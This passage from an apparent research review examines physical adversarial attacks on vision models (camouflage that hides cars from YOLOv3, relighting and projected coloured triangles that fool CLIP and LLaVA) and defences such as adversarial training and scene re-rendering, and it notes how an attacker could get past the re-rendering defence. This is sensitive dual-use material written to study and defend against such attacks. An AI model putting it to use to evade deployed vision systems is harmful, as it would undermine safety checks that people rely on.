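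The physical test used only YOLOv3. The next table compares its results with those for YOLOv3 in simulation and adds three camouflages, DTA, GCAC and GRAC. Each percentage is the detector's precision on the camouflaged car divided by its precision on the ordinary car.

| Method | Precision, simulation | Precision, toy car | Share left, simulation | Share left, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.525 | 0.913 | 100% | 100% |
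| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 | 66% | 91% |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 | 29% | 69% |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 | 23% | 62% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 | 21% | 38% |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 | 37% | 36% |
| *R-PGA* | 0.023 | 0.284 | 4% | 31% |

*R-PGA* remained the strongest attack on the toy car, but it removed only 69% of the detector's precision there, compared with 96% in simulation. Simulation also predicted the order of the other attacks poorly. GCAC looked much stronger than ACTIVE in simulation but was much weaker in photographs. Several differences between the tests could explain these changes, including camera position. The simulated cameras ranged from ground level to directly overhead, while the real one used only two heights. The simulated figures for the other attacks may also be unreliable, because another table in the paper gives the same numbers for different methods.

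*R-PGA*'s lead on the toy car did not consistently grow in difficult light, as it should have if the material model and relighting were the main reason for it. *R-PGA* was ahead of its closest rival by 3.6 points in normal light, 4.3 in strong light and 3.2 in low light. From normal to low light, the detector's precision rose by 18 points against *R-PGA* and 15 against ACTIVE. Low light weakened GCAC much more. The detector's precision against it was 0.235 in normal light, slightly lower than the 0.243 against ACTIVE, but 0.815 in low light.

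*R-PGA* also tests the attack with one part removed at a time, though only in simulation. The average precision rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without the material module, to 0.107 without the adapted background and to 0.097 without the worst-case sampling. The material module therefore contributed about twice as much as the sampling. But without that module, the attack loses the fitted roughness and metalness, the changes of light during optimisation, and the rule that each spot has one colour for all views. The colour rule alone could account for much of the module's contribution. The paper does not test an attack with the same lights and fixed colours but an entirely matt car, which would show what roughness and metalness add.

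### More realistic renderers

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* attributes the weak physical results of earlier car camouflages partly to training images that were not photorealistic enough. Its method, PAV-Camou, combines a differentiable renderer with a physically based one. The paper also cites the lack of a proper way to apply the camouflage to a real car. A flat print can stretch or end up in the wrong place on a curved body, so PAV-Camou adjusts how the texture map fits onto the 3D model. A better BRDF would not fix this placement problem, because it only changes how the surface reflects light.

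Liu and colleagues use the Optical Imaging Physical Process Driven Differentiable Renderer (OPDR), which improves the model of the pattern's own reflectance. It uses a BRDF to compute both direct light from the source and light from the surroundings. When Liu and colleagues moved several older attacks onto OPDR and optimised them again, the attacks' success rates rose. This is probably the fairest comparison of renderers, because each attack kept its own objective. But OPDR also smooths edges and handles textures differently, so the BRDF may not account for all of the gain, and they ran all of these tests in a simulator.

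Liu and colleagues then tested their own attack by photographing a 1:18 scale model car covered in printed film. The attack succeeded in about 66% of cases against the detectors used to make it, 73% against other convolutional detectors and 71% against transformers, compared with 77%, 82% and 80% in simulation. They attribute the drop of about 10 points to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they took the photographs. That is plausible, but they did not test it, as they could have by rebuilding one of those places in the renderer.

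### Inks, films and scale models

The same 10 points also include any loss caused by printing errors. An attacker can prepare for inaccurate colours by adding random colour errors during EOT or by using a printability penalty, but neither measures how much a particular print weakens the attack. Measuring the printed colours, putting those values back into the renderer and running the detector again would separate this loss from the others. Liu and colleagues and *R-PGA* don't report this step in their physical tests.

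Avoiding gloss is easier than reproducing it. Liu and colleagues printed on a matt film, which weakens reflections of the sky and lamps, so their result is a poor guide to what would happen under car lacquer. *R-PGA* marks the area for the camouflage with plain stickers before reconstructing the object. If the final print uses the same sticker material, the fitted roughness describes the print, not the car's paint. This is sensible for a sticker attack, but it avoids the harder task of matching a pattern to an existing glossy surface.

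Scale models introduce their own errors. *R-PGA*'s camera stood 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy car, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a real one. Printed dots do not shrink with the car, so the toy's pattern is relatively coarser. A dot 0.1 millimetres wide on the toy would be 2.4 millimetres wide on a full-size car. A lamp close to a toy also lights one end more strongly than the other, whereas the sun lights a real car evenly from end to end.

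Tests on a rigid toy also cannot show how a pattern would perform on cloth. The renderer in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* cannot bend objects, and the paper warns that results on flexible targets may differ significantly in physical tests.

### The camera's own processing

A camera sensor records light roughly in proportion to its brightness, but the camera then fills in missing colours, removes noise, adjusts the white balance, sharpens edges, applies a tone curve and usually compresses the result, so the values in the image file are no longer proportional to brightness. A common tone curve raises each brightness to the power 1/2.2. It maps two stripes with brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.28 to about 0.73 and 0.56, which shrinks their difference from 0.22 to 0.17. If both stripes are ten times darker, at 0.050 and 0.028, the curve enlarges their difference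 from 0.022 to about 0.06. A renderer that outputs plain brightness therefore gives the network the wrong contrast in both cases, even if its BRDF is perfect.

This can happen inside a simulator too. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal applies such a curve automatically on Windows but saves plain brightness on Linux servers without a display. The same scene could give a network different pictures on two computers, so they had to force the conversion on Linux.

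Noise removal and compression mainly affect fine detail. Distance does too, because each pixel covers more of the pattern when the camera is farther away. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this in simulation, with cameras 5 to 40 metres from the car. Removing the smoothness penalty from their attack lowered its success against convolutional detectors from 82% to 68%.

A camera's processing can strengthen a pattern as well as weaken it. Researchers have built patterns that fool a classifier when one camera processes the image but not when another does. They trained a network to imitate the processing, which gave them the gradients that the camera doesn't provide. An attack that fails on one phone may therefore still work on another, and a physical test with a single camera can't rule this out, however many photographs it includes.

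### From detectors to classifiers

The optical causes also apply to classifiers, because a pale print, a reflected window or a blurred stripe changes the photograph in the same way whichever network processes it. Viewpoint matters for classifiers too. Projected patterns fooled them far more often from new positions when the attacker had optimised the patterns for many viewpoints.

The percentages are less likely to carry over, because the two kinds of model fail differently. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker has to lower its score in every candidate box that covers it. A classifier fails as soon as one wrong class overtakes the right one, which may be easier to achieve but can also be easier to undo. If the wrong class leads by 36% to 34% in the renderer, the attack counts as a full success, but a slightly pale print could reverse it. Attackers can guard against this by requiring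 a high score for the wrong class, as Huang and Ling did with projected light.

Detectors often have to find a small car in a large scene, while classifiers usually receive an image mostly filled by the object. Distance and blur should therefore weaken attacks on classifiers less, at least if the photograph is cropped first. Classifiers may also depend more on surface patterns. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. If detectors miss few hydrants because they rely on outlines, as Phute and colleagues suggest, a repainted hydrant might fool such a classifier more easily than a detector.

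The choice of model could matter as much as these differences. *R-PGA*'s pattern, made with YOLOv3, lowered the average precision of GLIP, a newer and larger detector, only from 0.94 to 0.67, even in simulation. GLIP still found the car most of the time, although the paper describes this result as compromising the most advanced vision systems. Weak results against a current classifier in camera tests might therefore come from poor transfer between models and have little to do with optics.

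The physical tests in *R-PGA* and by Liu and colleagues changed only colour, so we can learn little from them about an attack that works through gloss. With the highlight formula used earlier, a deliberate change of roughness from 0.30 to 0.31 dims the centre of a highlight by about 6%. If the workshop's glaze comes out at 0.33 instead of 0.30, this error dims the centre by 17%, nearly three times as much as the attack does.

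## Training and other defences

A defender can't control the paint or lamps that an attacker uses, but can train the classifier on examples of what they do. The standard method is adversarial training. An attack alters each training image to raise the loss, and the network then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

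To train against material or lighting attacks, the defender would replace the altered image $x+\delta$ with a rendering $r(m+\delta)$ of an altered scene. This requires a 3D model of every object and a renderer fast enough to run throughout training. Most defenders have only photographs, so it matters whether training on altered pixels also protects against physical changes.

### Training on altered pixels

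Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this with two attacks that people can carry out on real objects. In one, the attacker prints a pattern on spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and in the other, the attacker puts stickers on stop signs. The researchers added the frames and stickers to image files instead of photographing real ones.

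They tried adversarial training with $L_\infty$ limits from 4 to 32 levels out of 255. They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (here 1,000) and returns the most common answer. Against strong versions of the spectacle attack, even the best adversarially trained network was right less than 40% of the time, and smoothing left accuracy below 20%. On stop signs, accuracy was below 50% with adversarial training and slightly above 60% with smoothing.

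The training did work against the attacks it was designed for. One face-recognition network, trained with limits that rose to 16 levels, kept 74% accuracy under a pixel attack of 8 levels that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Its weakness against spectacles therefore came from the difference between the two kinds of attack. This fits the ImageNet-UA results, where $L_\infty$ training helped little against most other distortions.

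Wu and colleagues then trained networks against an attack that more closely resembles stickers. It finds where a grey rectangle raises the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The resulting network classified over 90% of the stickered stop signs correctly. But a sticker hides only a small part of an object, whereas a new glaze or lamp changes the appearance of the whole object. The effect of gloss most similar to a sticker is perhaps a small, sharp highlight, which the paper did not test.

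### Lighting and shape attacks on ResNet

A defender who trains on rendered attacks has to recompute them as the network changes, so the attacks need to be quick to compute. Liu and colleagues introduced the hand-derived renderer in 2018, and their attacks usually took fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds. They used the renderer to change light and shape, measured how well these attacks generalised, and then trained against them.

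They attacked a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Small changes of shape turned a "banana" with a score of 99% into a "slug" with 91%, and a "loggerhead turtle" into an "assault rifle". Lighting attacks succeeded even when the researchers allowed only natural skies, although having just three numbers to adjust made failures harder to find. They then tried 5,000 adversarial examples made with ResNet on four other networks:

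| Attack | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 40.1% |

These rates may overstate transfer, because the four networks may have mislabelled some of the renderings even before they were altered. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which have the highest rates, are also the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs.

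Lighting attacks generalised much better than shape attacks to new views. The researchers took 500 views in which ResNet recognised an object and optimised the attack on only some of them. A light optimised for one view fooled the network in 29.4% of the unseen views, and one optimised for five views did so in 64.2%. For shape, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. A likely reason is that a smooth change of light affects large parts of an object similarly from many directions, whereas a shape attack relies on the shading of small areas that look different or disappear from other directions. Xiao and colleagues found that shape attacks can do better with more views over a narrower range.

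### Training with rendered oranges

Liu and colleagues ran the training test on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, including oranges. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet on these photographs plus 100 rendered pictures of oranges, about one image in 500. The renderings showed oranges from ten directions against plain grey backgrounds. In each round of training, they used the attack to update the light to fool the current version of the network. They also trained a control network with the same number of rendered oranges under random light.

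The researchers then photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. For each kind of training, the table gives the average accuracy of five networks on 500 of these photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on real oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and oranges under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% |

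All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the extra training did not noticeably reduce their accuracy there. The 25-point gap between random and adversarial light is the best evidence that choosing the light with gradients helped. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the two methods put different limits on how the light could change.

The rise from 4.6% to 40.4% is harder to interpret. The experiment had no control with rendered oranges under normal light, so the extra pictures of oranges may have mattered more than the variety of light. The paper also gives no accuracy for the real oranges under plain white light, so some of the ordinary network's failures may have come from the laboratory background or the camera.

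The tests used only oranges, and every added picture had the label "orange", so a network could have learned to give that answer for any round object in front of a plain background. Photographs of apples and lemons under the same projector would reveal this, but the ordinary CIFAR-100 test probably would not.

The projected patterns were not chosen to fool the trained networks, so the photographs test only whether a network copes with unusual light, which is easier than coping with an attack. There is some evidence that training also made the networks harder to fool, because the attack needed more drastic changes of light as training went on and sometimes failed within its limit of 30 steps. None of this involved gloss, because the renderer treats every surface as matt.

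### Training on scenes with many settings

*Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, by Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, came closer to training against changes of material. They used 3D models of 56 traffic signs and a differentiable renderer. The attacker controlled seven settings for the positions of the camera and light in one version of the test, and 17 settings in the other, which also included the colour of the light and the shininess of the sign. Each setting could change by up to 20% of its range.

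Gradient steps alone can get stuck in such a scene. For example, turning a sign slightly may uncover some of the background and suddenly change many pixels. Random sampling avoids this trap but becomes inefficient as the number of settings grows. The researchers therefore alternated the two:

1. Draw seven possible changes $\delta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely and in which directions the samples spread.
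2. Improve each one with three PGD steps.
3. Give the changes that produce the highest losses weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and discard the rest.
4. Move and reshape the distribution to favour these changes, then repeat. The whole search has eight rounds.

In simplified form, the last step is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+\alpha\sum_i w_i(\delta_i-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}}=\sum_i w_i(\delta_i-\mu)(\delta_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

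Suppose there is only one setting, $\mu$ is 0, and the two best changes are 0.1 and 0.2, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With $\alpha=1$, the next samples centre on 0.16. The new variance is 0.028, so the samples typically fall within about 0.17 of that value. The gradient steps improve individual samples, and the distribution is used to choose which region to search next.

An ordinary classifier was right on 95% of unaltered test renderings. The combined search reduced this to 46% with seven settings and 20% with 17. The researchers then trained classifiers in several ways and attacked them again, with these accuracies:

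| Training method | 7 settings | 17 settings, combined search | 17 settings, gradients from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Random scenes, no attack | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Random search | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| Evolutionary sampling without gradients | 89% | 38% | 64% |
| Gradients from random starts | 80% | 55% | 73% |
| Sampling and gradients combined | 89% | 63% | 73% |

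With 17 settings, combined training beat training on gradients from random starts by eight points when the test used the combined search, but the two tied when the test used gradients from random starts. Both did far better than training on a steady supply of random scenes, which left the network at 20% accuracy under the combined search. Random light had helped much more with the oranges, probably because nobody had chosen the light in those photographs to fool the network.

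TRADES is a form of adversarial training designed for pixel attacks. In the seven-setting test, it scored 28%, while an untrained defence scored 27% under the same attack. Venkatesh and colleagues probably applied TRADES to pixels here. If they did, this result is the most direct evidence that resistance to pixel attacks offers almost no protection when the camera and light change.

The role of gloss remains unclear. Increasing the settings from seven to 17 made the ordinary classifier much easier to fool, but nine of the ten added settings appear to describe the colour of the light and only one the gloss. The paper did not test gloss separately, and all the signs were simulated. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) notes that a general-purpose ray tracer could already compute gradients for materials as well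 as light, so a lack of tools doesn't explain this gap in the evidence.

### Training for attacks the defender has not seen

A defender can't train on every glaze, lamp and pattern, so some researchers look for training that also helps against unfamiliar attacks. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed cap on pixel changes with a penalty on their total size:

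$$\max_\delta\;L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

Under a cap, the attack usually changes every image by the full amount allowed. With a penalty, it makes a larger change only if this raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty. If $\lambda=2$, for instance, increasing the size of the change by 0.1 must raise the loss by more than 0.2. The attack therefore makes large changes to images that the network classifies confidently and almost no change to images that it already gets badly wrong.

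Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that a fixed $\lambda$ limits how quickly the loss can rise as an attack gets slightly larger, and so limits the damage from slightly different attacks. This holds only if the new attack changes the image by a similar total amount, and a new lamp or a moved highlight may change it far more.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy against unseen distortions rose to 55.4%, from 49.4% for the best earlier method. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it rose from 37.4% to 40.5%. But over 60% of the ImageNet gain came from higher accuracy on random noise and blur, which no attacker had optimised.

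On ImageNet, the new method was not the best defence against recolouring or fog, the tested distortions closest to a change of material or light. It scored 34.3% on recolouring, compared with 37.7% for a network trained on distortions of JPEG files. On fog, it scored 17.2%, compared with 17.5% for ordinary $L_2$ training. The tests did not include rendered changes of gloss or lighting.

### Estimating the scene and rendering it again

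Some defences try to undo the attack before classifying the image. Zeng and colleagues proposed finding the scene that best explains a picture, rendering that scene and classifying the new picture:

$$\hat m=\arg\min_m\|x-r(m)\|_1,\qquad \text{answer}=f\big(r(\hat m)\big)$$

Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a plain matt mug both have a brightness of 0.50, and a pixel attack changes them to 0.51 and 0.49. A renderer that allows only one albedo for the whole mug can't reproduce this difference, and fitting that albedo to many such pairs returns both pixels to about 0.50. The pattern disappears, as it did in nearly all of the re-rendered pixel attacks.

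Now suppose an attacker dims the lamp so that both pixels fall to 0.45. The renderer can reproduce this change exactly, so the new picture is just as misleading as the old one. In tests, attacks on all the physical parameters together nearly always succeeded, and the renderer can describe every scene they altered. The defence therefore removes the attacks that are hard to carry out physically and leaves those that are easier.

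An attacker who knows about the defence could also make a pixel attack survive it. Instead of aiming at the classifier alone, the attacker would look for pixel changes that lead the fitting step to a misleading scene. If the fitting consists of differentiable steps, the chain rule supplies the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial\hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat m}{\partial x}$$

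Otherwise, the attacker can estimate it by making small changes and running the defence again. Zeng and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. Wu and colleagues point out that stronger attacks soon defeated many other defences that lacked a formal guarantee.

With real photographs, the defender also has to estimate the object's shape, lighting and material together. If the estimate is poor, the new picture may lose details that the classifier needs, even if the original photograph was not attacked.

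*OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of unusual conditions in natural images, avoids some of this by comparing features instead of pixels. Its classifier, RCNet, has a 3D mesh for each class with learned features on its surface. It renders these as a map of features, turns the mesh until the map fits the photograph's features as closely as possible, and chooses the class with the best fit. Some changes in colour and light can alter the pixels without altering the features. But a neural network produces the features, so an attacker could try to alter them too. A faster version adds an ordinary classification layer, which the paper describes as not robust and which would be an obvious target.

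A robot can also move its camera and look again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* trains one network to combine successive views and another to choose where to move next, with a reward for reducing both error and uncertainty. The paper reports that this cut the success of attacks by 95%, but those attacks used adversarial patches. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that moving the camera would work well against altered shapes, which rarely fooled ResNet from new views, and less well against altered light. A second view is particularly useful against altered gloss because highlights, unlike paint, move with the viewer.

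### Lighting tests on vision-language models

Recent lighting tests have moved from ordinary classifiers to vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify a picture by choosing the written label that best matches it.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, relit 300 photographs with IC-Light, an image generator that changes a picture's lighting. Their attack adjusts the position, strength and spread of three soft light sources. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used the same photographs but added a single coloured triangle, much like the patches in earlier reflected-light attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP when choosing from 80 labels.

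| Pictures | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Random relighting | 71% | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Optimised relighting | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Optimised coloured triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

Random relighting accounts for half of the loss on OpenCLIP and Meta-CLIP and over 60% on OpenAI CLIP. Some of that loss may not come from the lighting, because IC-Light generates a new picture and can alter details of the object. Passing the photographs through IC-Light without changing the lighting would be a useful control. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale, giving the originals 3.65 and the optimised versions about 2.1.

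The triangle was stronger but less realistic. It replaced half of the colour beneath it in the image file, so it could darken a surface, which added light can't do. The study also did not report results for randomly placed triangles, which had caused most of the errors in Hu and Shi's similar test.

Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. They filmed the objects for five to seven seconds, and the CLIP models gave wrong labels. The models' ranking on edited files poorly predicted their ranking on the videos. OpenAI CLIP was the easiest to fool with edited files but among the harder ones to fool in the videos.

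Pictures optimised against CLIP also misled models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 judged 64% of LLaVA-1.6's answers correct on the original pictures, 50% after random relighting, 43% after optimised relighting and 26% with the triangle. LLaVA-1.6 dates from early 2024, and neither study tested a newer model of this kind, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

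Both studies changed the lighting rather than the material, and neither trained a model to resist the attack. Their search methods would make such training require a lot of computation. Liu, Ruan and colleagues treated the relighting model IC-Light as non-differentiable and generated up to 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used IC-Light, but started from a ChatGPT suggestion and used gradients to adjust the reference image that sets the lighting. If the gradient method needs far fewer trials, a defender could use it to train on relit photographs without building 3D models of the objects.
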